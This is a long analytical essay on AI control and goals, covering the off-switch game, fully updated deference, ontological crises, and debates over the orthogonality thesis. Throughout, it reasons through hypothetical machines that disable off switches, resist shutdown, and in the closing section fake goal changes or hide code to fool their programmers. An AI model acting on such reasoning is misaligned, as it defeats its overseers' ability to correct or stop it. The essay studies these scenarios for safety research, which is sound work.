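The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass human control, for example by disabling its off switch. It can tell the human what it wants to do and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The action's value to the human may be positive or negative, and switching off has a value of zero. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know exactly what that is, and she can't write it all down.

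Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human will allow the action if it is good and press the switch if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

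Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never loses by waiting if the human always chooses correctly. In this example, waiting is better than acting at once by 0.4 × 20 = 8, because the robot avoids the harm of the bad action. It is better than switching off by 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the robot still gets the benefit of the good action. Switching off is the better of these two alternatives, so the robot gains 6 by waiting.

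The gain depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it becomes more confident that the action is good, with the same possible values of +10 and −20, the figures change as follows:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the human | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

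A robot that is certain of the value of its action gains nothing by waiting for a human to decide whether to switch it off, and it loses if the human makes mistakes. Suppose acting at once is worth 10 and the human would wrongly switch the robot off one time in a hundred. Waiting is then worth 9.9, so the robot disables the switch.

An uncertain robot can tolerate a much less reliable human. Suppose she makes the wrong choice equally often whether the action is good or bad. If the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good, waiting is the best choice unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. If it thinks the chance is 99%, that limit falls to about 2%. If she decided whether to press the switch by flipping a fair coin, the robot would learn nothing from her decision, and in the original example waiting would be worth −1.

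A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving properly, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much good a robot would do at different levels of uncertainty, and found that it did the most when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. A robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that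 is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done.

Later work supports the importance of uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates a preference to a robot, which uses that message to estimate what she values. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her values, and even that may not be enough.

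These results don't show that any intelligent machine would doubt its goal. The robot defers because its designers gave it the objective of doing what is best for the human, and because it expects her to know something about this that it doesn't. Uncertainty wouldn't make a machine defer if it couldn't learn more about its goal. If such a machine thought paperclips and staples were equally likely to be the right goal, it would maximize the average of the two.

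### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to using uncertainty to keep machines under control.

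Suppose a machine thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and starts making blue paperclips. When its programmers rush to the off switch, it concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and that red paperclips and yellow staples are equally likely to be right. It would score 100 by making only the right product and 0 by making only the wrong one, so guessing has an expected score of 50. Making half of each also scores 50.

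If the machine shuts down, the programmers will pursue whatever they really want. It expects them to be less efficient than it would be and to score 60, but 60 is better than 50, so it lets them switch it off. It defers even though it thinks they are less capable, because they know which product is correct.

Arbital then adds another option. The machine could avoid being shut down, study people until it knows what they want, and then get to work. If it expects to identify the correct product 95% of the time, this option has an expected score of 95. The machine therefore resists shutdown while it is still uncertain, because it expects to be less uncertain later.

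Making the machine believe that it can't learn what people want by observing them is a possible remedy, but it would also remove the machine's reason to accept being shut down. The machine was willing to shut down only because it expected people to behave differently depending on which goal was correct, and it could learn from those differences. If people's behaviour doesn't depend on the correct goal, the machine has no reason to expect them to make better decisions than it would. And if no evidence could ever show which goal is correct, the machine will act on the average of the remaining possibilities, which is the same as having a fixed objective.

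Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The goal takes account of only that one human wish. The programmers beg the machine to shut down, arguing that if people survive, they will probably fill the universe with things in their favourite colour, so the machine will at least get the colour right. It asks what the colour is, and when they tell it red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

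Russell replied to the post that a machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out everything better from the start. The way a machine updates its beliefs supports him. Suppose it starts by giving a one-in-a-million chance to the idea that people want no office supplies at all, and each protest is ten times as likely if that idea is true as if it is false. After six independent protests the odds are about even, and after nine they are about a thousand to one in favour. But if the machine starts with a probability of zero, no number of protests can raise it.

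Russell also argued that staying switched on to gather information is itself an action. The machine would ask permission unless it was sure this would do no harm. It could do harm if, for example, it was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering. It will then act on the average of what it believes. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead to an average so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. The machine could foresee the point at which it would stop asking and would protect itself in advance.

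They also disagreed about how much progress the approach is. Russell compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a correct method is much easier than guessing the answer, and nobody would say that the method merely postpones the problem. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves, but said that nobody has the right rule yet and that a machine with the wrong one would not let anyone fix it.

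According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the machine could end up wrong about what people want in a way that nobody can correct. If its learning rule is sound, its goal will eventually match what people want, and its refusal to shut down may do little harm. Russell adds that a machine whose goal gave people 99.9% of what they could have had would probably still leave them far better off than they could manage alone. If the rule is unsound, the machine's initial uncertainty about what people want only delays the problem.

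Designers can use uncertainty to make a machine question its goal, but they still have to specify what the machine is uncertain about and what counts as evidence. A superintelligence would follow a bad learning rule more effectively than a simpler machine would.

### When the machine's concepts change

One item on Loosemore's list is his claim that many of the machine's concepts may not correspond clearly to anything in the world. If "paperclip" turns out to be one of them, even a machine that cares only about paperclips, and not about what its makers meant, will have to reinterpret its goal.

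An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. If the agent defines its goal in terms of one model and then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. In de Blanc's example, a machine that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Quantum physics doesn't treat atoms as clearly defined objects, and the machine's new model may not mention them at all, so the machine has to translate its goal before it can plan.

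A paperclip maximizer could face the same problem if it defined a clip as a certain arrangement of iron atoms. It would have to decide which patterns in its new physics counted as clips. It might choose the patterns that behave like ordinary clips, or also include much smaller ones with the same shape. It might even conclude that nothing counts as a clip. Then every plan would score the same, and it would have no reason to do anything. Some of these choices would be much safer for people than others, but the machine wouldn't choose one for that reason.

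De Blanc proposes that the agent translate its goal by comparing the structure of the two models. The agent tries to match the states of the new model to those of the old one, ignoring their names, so that both models give nearly the same predictions about what the agent will observe and what its actions will do. It then gives each new state the value of the old state or states that correspond to it.

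De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers a fifth position. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and in the best result the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one. The new middle position matched each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. The agent's translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

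Other goals would translate less neatly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions. Under the same match, the fourth position in the new corridor would have a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about 0.5. The agent would now have some reason to stand in the middle position, which didn't exist in its old model, and its goal would have changed slightly without anyone deciding to change it.

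This calculation does not use the makers' wishes. The method would give the same answer whether they wanted the agent at the right-hand end to guard a door, for some other reason, or by mistake. A critic might say that an intelligent machine would ask what paperclips are for before deciding what counts as one, but the answer would affect the meaning of its goal only if its method of translation took people's purposes into account.

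De Blanc doesn't claim to have solved the problem. His method works only for models with a limited number of states and takes too much computing power for large ones. He considers avoiding the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when the machine's theory changes. But the readings are only a stand-in for what its makers care about, and the machine might tamper with them.

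The problem also affects machines with better goals. The robot in the off-switch game has to know what counts as a human and what counts as a benefit to her. If it adopted a new model of the world that described people in completely different terms, it would have to translate both concepts, and a poor translation could move its goal away from human wishes even if its designers had got the goal right. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, because a machine meant to preserve human values may need to reinterpret them in the same way.

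## The charge that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object to the argument's logic, whereas the earlier objections were predictions about how a superintelligent machine would behave. They accept both main premises of the argument for danger on a charitable reading, but deny that the conclusion follows, because "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

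### The reconstructed argument

Müller and Cannon set out what they take to be the standard argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

They call the first premise the *singularity claim*, after a popular name for the moment when machines overtake people. The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version in 1965. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

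People who defend the singularity claim usually describe superintelligence as human intelligence, but more of it. Losing control of it seems plausible because we picture something like ourselves, only much cleverer. This is general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, including Bostrom, use "intelligence" to mean only instrumental intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than 70 earlier definitions and similarly describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Müller and Cannon also mention AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that works out how to get the most reward in an unknown environment. Someone else supplies the rule for what counts as reward, and AIXI cannot revise it.

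With the two meanings marked, the argument becomes:

1. Superintelligent (*general*) AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence (*instrumental*) can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent (*general and instrumental*) AI poses an existential risk.

Both premises may now be true, but they are about different things. Some birds can fly and some birds weigh 100 kilograms, but no living bird does both. Similarly, some machines might be able to escape human control and some might be able to have any goal, without any machine being able to do both.

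An obvious reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon find this plausible but don't think it helps, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a general intelligence. By analogy, a pair of legs can carry someone in any direction, including off a cliff, but a walker also has eyes and will stop at the edge. Müller and Cannon expect reflection on goals to stop a superintelligence in a similar way.

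The analogy also suggests that their case leaves out the role of goals. Seeing the edge stops the walker only because the walker wants to live, and someone who wanted to jump would use the same eyesight to find it.

### General intelligence in both premises

One way to repair the argument is to use general intelligence in both premises, but Müller and Cannon think this makes the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. People often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict, and they can imagine moral progress for themselves and for whole societies. An intellect that greatly surpassed ours should be able to do the same.

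Müller and Cannon consider four ways to resist this conclusion. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, or they might be able to but never do it. They might reflect on their goals but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

This is true, but it shows only that a general intelligence can revise its goals. To refute the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that a mind with enough general intelligence could not keep certain goals. Many capable people in history thought at length about their cruel aims and kept them.

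They also say that the thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's wording does not deny this. It concerns which goals an agent can have, and an agent may be able to examine a goal and still keep it. The philosopher Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that objections based on moral ability misconstrue the thesis for this reason. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about what it ought to do. Dung accepts that it could probably reconsider its goals, but thinks it might have no motive to change them.

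Reflection could also make a machine worse. In *Existentialist Risk*, the podcast host Blackman interviewed the professors Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, who argue that a machine with general intelligence would also have the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values its makers gave it. If they are right, reflection could lead a machine to abandon a good goal as well as a bad one.

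Müller discussed the paper on LessWrong, where he posts as VCM. When a reader pointed out that a machine might revise its goals in a bad direction, he answered that the paper could be said to assume that the results of reflection "are not random". But results can be bad without being random, as they would be if a machine always ended up valuing its own survival above everything else.

He also said that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another. They did not know whether an agent has to keep some goal fixed to judge its other goals by. If so, that goal would be a final goal in Bostrom's sense, and reflection would change only the goals that serve it.

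### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The argument could instead use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could be superintelligent in this sense, although it is puzzling how something so clever could lack common sense. But they doubt that such a machine would threaten humanity.

AlphaGo and AlphaZero play board games better than any human, so they already have superhuman instrumental intelligence in that domain. They are not dangerous, and it is hard to see how playing even better would make them so. A chess program has no information about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like. Müller and Cannon ask how it could ever come to consider anything beyond the board.

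They think defenders of the argument skip this step. Omohundro described a computer whose goal is to maximize its chess performance. It works out that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival would help. It might go on to study its opponents' psychology, or decide that the safest course is to kill everyone. It must already have stopped treating chess as just moving pieces to have any of these thoughts.

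Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider *frame*. The word comes from the frame problem in AI, which in its most general form is the problem of specifying what is relevant in a situation. People change frames easily. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or may feel obliged to stop because something more important has come up.

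Their main illustration is a foot soldier and a general. The soldier's orders define his problem, and he looks for good ways to carry them out and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may even decide to lose one battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would have to think like the general to threaten humanity. Russell assumes a machine that can think this way when he remarks that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out that its own survival matters would not also work out that it should reflect on its goals. They think any line between the two inferences would be arbitrary.

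Writing as VCM, Müller treated the difference as one of degree. He thought purely instrumental intelligence would be "very limited", and that a machine general enough to be an existential risk would be too general for the orthogonality thesis to apply. The paper likewise describes a continuum, from strictly instrumental intelligence to the unlimited consideration of goals. Müller and Cannon don't believe any point on it is both general enough to be dangerous and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection. They allow that there may be technical designs that achieve such a "middle way" but don't examine any, which is a considerable gap in a paper that claims these properties can't be combined.

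### What AlphaGo+++ could think

To show how arbitrary the line is, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved Go program with superhuman instrumental intelligence. They list fourteen thoughts it might have. Defenders of the argument, they say, expect it to have the first four:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances of achieving its goals.
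- Killing all humans would improve its chances of winning.

Defenders are supposed to regard the other ten as unavailable to the machine. These include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that the machine is responsible for its actions, that world domination may involve suffering and the violation of rights, that keeping promises is better than breaking them, and that some things are more important than the machine's winning at Go.

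Häggström replied a few months later that "accessible" can mean two things. A thought is *weakly accessible* to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them and a superintelligence can consider whatever people can.

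Whether a thought is strongly accessible depends partly on whether it is true. Häggström's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent would find harder to believe because intelligence includes the ability to reject false claims. If AlphaGo+++ fails to conclude that killing all humans has negative utility, the reason may be that the claim is false as the machine understands it. For an agent that values only winning at Go, an outcome has negative utility if it means fewer wins. If the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility.

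This reading makes things too easy for Häggström because it turns a moral claim into a claim about Go. In the LessWrong discussion, VCM explained another item on the list, the thought that maximal overall utility is better than minimal. He and Cannon used "utility" in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's sense, in terms of pleasure and pain. He wrote that readers didn't need to agree with the claim, only to agree that it was worth considering. On his and Cannon's interpretation, the orthogonality thesis implies that a machine cannot consider it.

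Häggström has a better answer for claims of this kind. He accepts that AlphaGo+++ could work out that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering or violate the Ten Commandments. But its goal would still be to win at Go, so neither conclusion would change its plans. The orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that considers Bentham's claim, or even accepts it.

### Häggström on the four possibilities

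Häggström also considers the four ways a superintelligence might fail to act on a better goal. He rejects the idea that it would be unable to reflect, because that would contradict the definition of superintelligence.

He also rejects the idea that the machine would revise its goal but not act on the new one. In AI theory, a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so a machine that ignored its new goal would not really have adopted it. This answer relies on a definition, and a critic might object that people often fail to act on goals they sincerely hold. But relying on the definition doesn't weaken his argument, because a machine that said it had given up making paperclips but kept making them would be just as dangerous whatever we called its goal.

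A superintelligence would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. It is less clear whether it would reflect on its final goals. Häggström notes that people seem to reflect on their lives more than other animals do, and that "extrapolating wildly" from this would suggest a superintelligence might reflect even more. He considers the question open and thinks the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

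That leaves the possibility that a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal but not revise it. Häggström defends this possibility, with some exceptions, arguing that the machine would use its current goal to judge any proposed replacement. Dung compares this to someone who wants their football team to win, and who would make that less likely by switching their support to the other side. Häggström admits that part of his defence becomes circular if there are moral truths that would compel any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them. So neither the definition of superintelligence nor the charge of equivocation settles whether goals would survive reflection.

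### Is all intelligence instrumental?

Häggström replies to the charge of equivocation that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal. Even skill in moral philosophy could be useful to a paperclip maximizer, for example in gaining people's trust. On this view, general intelligence is instrumental intelligence that covers many domains, so "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises.

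This removes the ambiguity but doesn't show that the orthogonality thesis is true. An ability can be useful for any goal and still tend to change the goals of whoever acquires it. Someone might study medicine to get rich and come to care about the patients after a few years on the wards. Dung points out in a footnote that Müller and Cannon reject the orthogonality thesis only on the reading of "intelligence" that would make the argument valid. To answer them, a defender has to show that the thesis holds on that reading.

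### A version with one premise

It is possible to avoid the ambiguity by leaving the word "intelligence" out:

1. Some agent able to escape human control could keep a harmful final goal.
2. Therefore some agent could escape human control and pursue a harmful final goal.

The argument's premise is that a single agent could be superintelligent and also have a harmful goal, meaning one whose pursuit would destroy humanity if nobody stopped it. The argument doesn't combine a claim about one kind of agent with a claim about another. The premise is like the claim that there is a 100-kilogram bird that can fly. It may be false, but the conclusion follows from it.

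Müller came close to this version himself. Writing as VCM, he restated the argument as a conditional: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. He didn't dispute the conditional, but he doubted that one system could have both properties. He also agreed with a reader that the argument might not need the claim that a superintelligence would definitely be out of control.

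The one-premise version is weaker than his in other ways too. It requires only that the agent could have a harmful goal, not that it could have any goal whatsoever. A proof that no intelligent mind could care about counting grains of sand wouldn't refute it, as long as some other harmful goal remained possible. The agent also doesn't have to be a superintelligence. Dung thinks it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity if it surpassed people in some strategically important domains. If those domains included computer hacking and military planning but not moral philosophy, Bostrom's definition would give us no reason to expect any moral insight from the AI. And the AI would have to keep its harmful goal only long enough to do the damage.

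A critic might suspect that the ambiguity remains hidden in the phrase "able to escape human control". Perhaps an agent needs general intelligence to escape, and perhaps no agent with general intelligence would keep a harmful goal. But this critic is denying the premise, so the dispute is about what such agents would be like, not about what "intelligence" means.

Müller and Cannon's criticism still shows that defenders of the argument have to give reasons for believing in the dangerous combination. The original argument seemed to derive the danger from two claims that many people would accept separately, but the rebuilt version includes the combination as a premise.

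### How strong the conclusion is

The "could" in the premise may mean a logical possibility or a realistic chance, and the conclusion can be no stronger than the meaning intended. Müller, writing as VCM, asked whether a valid argument might rest on a "sufficient probability" of high risk from instrumental intelligence.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds an agent able to escape human control, a 10% chance that such an agent starts with a harmful final goal, and a 50% chance that it keeps the goal long enough to act on it. The chance of disaster is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. If reflection instead removed a harmful goal in time in 99 cases out of 100, the chance of disaster would fall to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, and it would reach zero only if reflection worked every time.

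If Müller and Cannon are right that no kind of intelligence is both general enough and instrumental enough, the last factor is zero. Their evidence that people sometimes revise their goals could support a lower figure, but not zero. Häggström reasons similarly about his own doubts: an existential risk is a probability that something will go wrong, so the possibility that a superintelligence would discover and follow moral truths lowers the risk without removing it. He adds that "nonzero" shouldn't be taken to mean "very small", and puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

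Müller and Cannon also think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They say this would not involve general superintelligence or a singularity, so the problem of controlling AI would take "a very different shape". They admit that they may be mistaken, and say that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake. But they deny that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do enough to escape human control altogether. Their concessions put them closer to the defenders than the title of their paper suggests.

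Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument, but the one-premise version needs neither. The first is a form of relativism on which no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. They complain that nobody has stated or defended this assumption. Even without relativism, though, a machine could keep a goal that really was worse than the alternatives. The second repair is to suppose that a superintelligence could have moral insight without the motivation to act on it. They observe that this would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, but they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be a threat. A machine with no motivation at all would probably do nothing, but the paperclip maximizer lacks only moral motivation. It still has a very strong motivation to make paperclips.

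### The dispute over the premise

More recent papers mostly debate whether the premises are true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a modest version of the orthogonality thesis, roughly that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That is enough to sustain the one-premise argument, though it doesn't show how likely a harmful goal would be.

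*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even a modest separation of this kind. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is never neutral. This objection disputes the truth of the premise, and it would apply even if everyone used "intelligence" in the same way. The paper may be right about evolution, but intelligence shaped by an animal's own needs can still be dangerous to others, as a wolf's is to sheep. To rule out the dangerous combination, a critic would have to show that intelligence comes with values that are safe for us.

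Other critics question instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis strongly enough to support the argument that AI will seek power and so endanger humanity. Without instrumental convergence, a machine that wanted to win at chess might have no reason to seek power. Its goal would then be harmless, and the 10% in the invented calculation would be too high. But some goals, such as turning all available matter into paperclips, would still be harmful, because achieving them would require taking what people have.

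The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who applies the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence needs substantial new arguments for it. Armstrong defended the thesis so that people who expect a clever machine to discover the right morality would have to argue for that view instead of assuming it. Both demands are fair. Müller and Cannon don't have to prove that the dangerous combination is impossible if they claim only that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk, but they do if they claim that no kind of intelligence allows it.

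### Widening the means and judging the ends

Müller and Cannon's best reason for doubting the premise is their claim that a machine able to look beyond the board would also be able to question its goal. This assumes that finding new means and judging ends are the same ability, or at least that a machine with the first would also have the second.

A simple planning machine can gain new options without gaining a new goal. Suppose a Go program can consider only moves on the board, and its best line of play gives it a 60% chance of winning. Its programmers then give it a model of the world that includes its opponent, money and the power supply. The program calculates that a bribe would raise its chance of winning to 95%, so it offers one. It still ranks its options by the chance of winning, because a better model of the world doesn't by itself change the objective.

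The example also shows that a chess machine won't come to consider anything beyond the board just by getting better at chess. For that, someone has to build or train a machine with a model of the wider world, and that machine would be general in what it could think about while still having a narrow goal.

The general in Müller and Cannon's illustration also keeps her final goal, since she gives up a battle in order to win the war. She could ask whether the war was just, but that is a different question, and a brilliant general might never ask it. The adult who lets the child win also keeps the same final goal if the aim was for both of them to have a good time, because winning was only a means to it.

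A less arbitrary way to divide the thoughts of AlphaGo+++ is by how each one affects the machine's chance of winning. This division doesn't match the one that Müller and Cannon attribute to defenders of the argument.

| Thought | Müller and Cannon's list | Possible effect on winning |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot win if someone turns it off | Open | It should protect its power supply |
| World domination may involve suffering | Closed | People who suffer may fight back |
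| Keeping promises is better than breaking them | Closed | People may help a machine they can trust |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Closed | Inconsistent goals could waste its effort |
| Some things are more important than its winning at Go | Closed | None, unless people reward it for agreeing |

A machine built only to win would have reason to think about most of these, including several that sound ethical, but no reason to let the last one guide its choices. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can see what is relevant would not see the relevance of reflecting on its goals. The answer is that relevance depends on a purpose. If the purpose is winning at Go, the power supply is relevant, but whether winning is worthwhile usually isn't.

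This works for machines that keep their goals separate from their knowledge of the world. People don't seem to keep the two separate. Thinking about the consequences of what we want often changes what we want, and we can't always tell whether we have found a new goal or a better way to reach an old one. Häggström suggests that humans are flexible about goals because we are confused about what our final goals are. That may be true of some people, but the explanation is convenient for defenders of the orthogonality thesis, since it counts moral reflection as confusion without showing that moral questions have no correct answers.

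Dung gives two other explanations. Perhaps the real final goals of human beings are basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by thinking about them. Or perhaps intelligence is independent of final goals in machines but not in people. The second explanation seems stronger, because people go on hunger strike for causes they have reasoned their way into, and those causes are hard to see as a means to getting food.

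Müller, writing as VCM, raised a related doubt. People who write about instrumental intelligence tend to imagine having the machine's utility function and then ask what they would do. He thought this "me in the machine" picture might not describe the machines engineers are building. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who expects a machine to reflect on its goals because people do.

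Finding means and judging ends could also be different abilities that are hard to separate in practice. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as one piece of evidence. If he is right, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton doesn't claim this holds for every possible superintelligence, so his hypothesis makes the dangerous combination less likely but doesn't rule it out.

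Dung replies that to refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. For example, the critic would have to show that a machine must care about suffering, and not merely understand it, before it can predict and outmanoeuvre people.

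## Would reflection or moral insight replace the goal?

A machine that asks whether its goal is worth pursuing needs a standard for judging it. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer wondering whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. Suppose it predicts that it will make a trillion clips if it keeps its present goal and a thousand if it switches. It has not yet switched, so it ranks these outcomes by the number of clips and keeps its present goal.

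Switching from making paperclips to protecting forests might save a billion hectares of forest that would otherwise be lost, but this is a reason to switch only for a machine that already cares about forests.

A machine that judges possible changes by its present goal has reason to preserve that goal. Bostrom applies this argument only to final goals. A paperclip maximizer would stop collecting steel as soon as it learned that aluminium made better clips, because steel was only a means to making them. He also thinks that for software, which can easily copy itself, preserving the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. The machine could accept its own deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on, but it would lose nearly everything it cared about if it kept running with a different goal.

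In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask readers to imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that maximizes paperclips. It is about to turn them into paperclips but will listen to objections first. If the machine had made a mathematical error, pointing it out might save them. Otherwise, the only argument that could matter to it is that sparing them would eventually lead to more paperclips.

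### When giving up the goal serves it

An agent can sometimes best achieve its goal by giving it up. In Häggström's example, a far more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximizer, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer rewrites its own goal because obeying will lead to more paperclips.

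It doesn't have to be sure that the ultimatum is genuine. Suppose the earlier figures apply if the captor is bluffing, so that refusing yields 10¹² clips and obeying yields 10³. Obeying is still better if the ultimatum has more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being genuine.

| Chance that the ultimatum is genuine | Expected clips if it refuses | Expected clips if it obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹² | 10³ |
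| 1 in 1 million | about 10¹² | about 10¹¹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10¹² | about 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 0 | 10¹⁷ |

A paperclip maximizer could therefore lose its goal to a fairly implausible bluff. Miller and colleagues suggest it might protect itself by changing its objective in advance, so that giving in to threats scores badly. According to Häggström, the example works under both classical approaches to decision theory, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and disputed approach intended partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.

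Miller and colleagues describe a wider class of cases. A machine may want to change its objective if other agents can at least partly observe it and will treat the machine better as a result, provided the change also serves the old objective. In one example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents would both get nothing. In another, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies gives itself a strong dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these count toward its original goal.

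A machine could also change its objective to reassure its makers. Suppose a new paperclip maximizer would make 10¹² clips if its programmers left it running, but thinks there is a 99% chance that they will switch it off. Its expected yield is 10¹⁰. It could promise to look after them, but they would realize that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. Suppose that if it instead rewrote its objective to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and let them check, they would leave it running and it would make 10¹¹ clips. That is ten times the expected yield of doing nothing, so it makes the change. It then no longer wants to turn the programmers into paperclips, even when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

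Changing its objective could make a paperclip maximizer safer, but this isn't reliable, because the machine would do even better by its original objective if it only pretended to change. If the programmers would switch it off for pretending, pretending is still the better plan as long as it has more than a 10% chance of fooling them. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence of a change that is hard to fake. They add that a machine might really change its objective but hide code that would later restore the old one.

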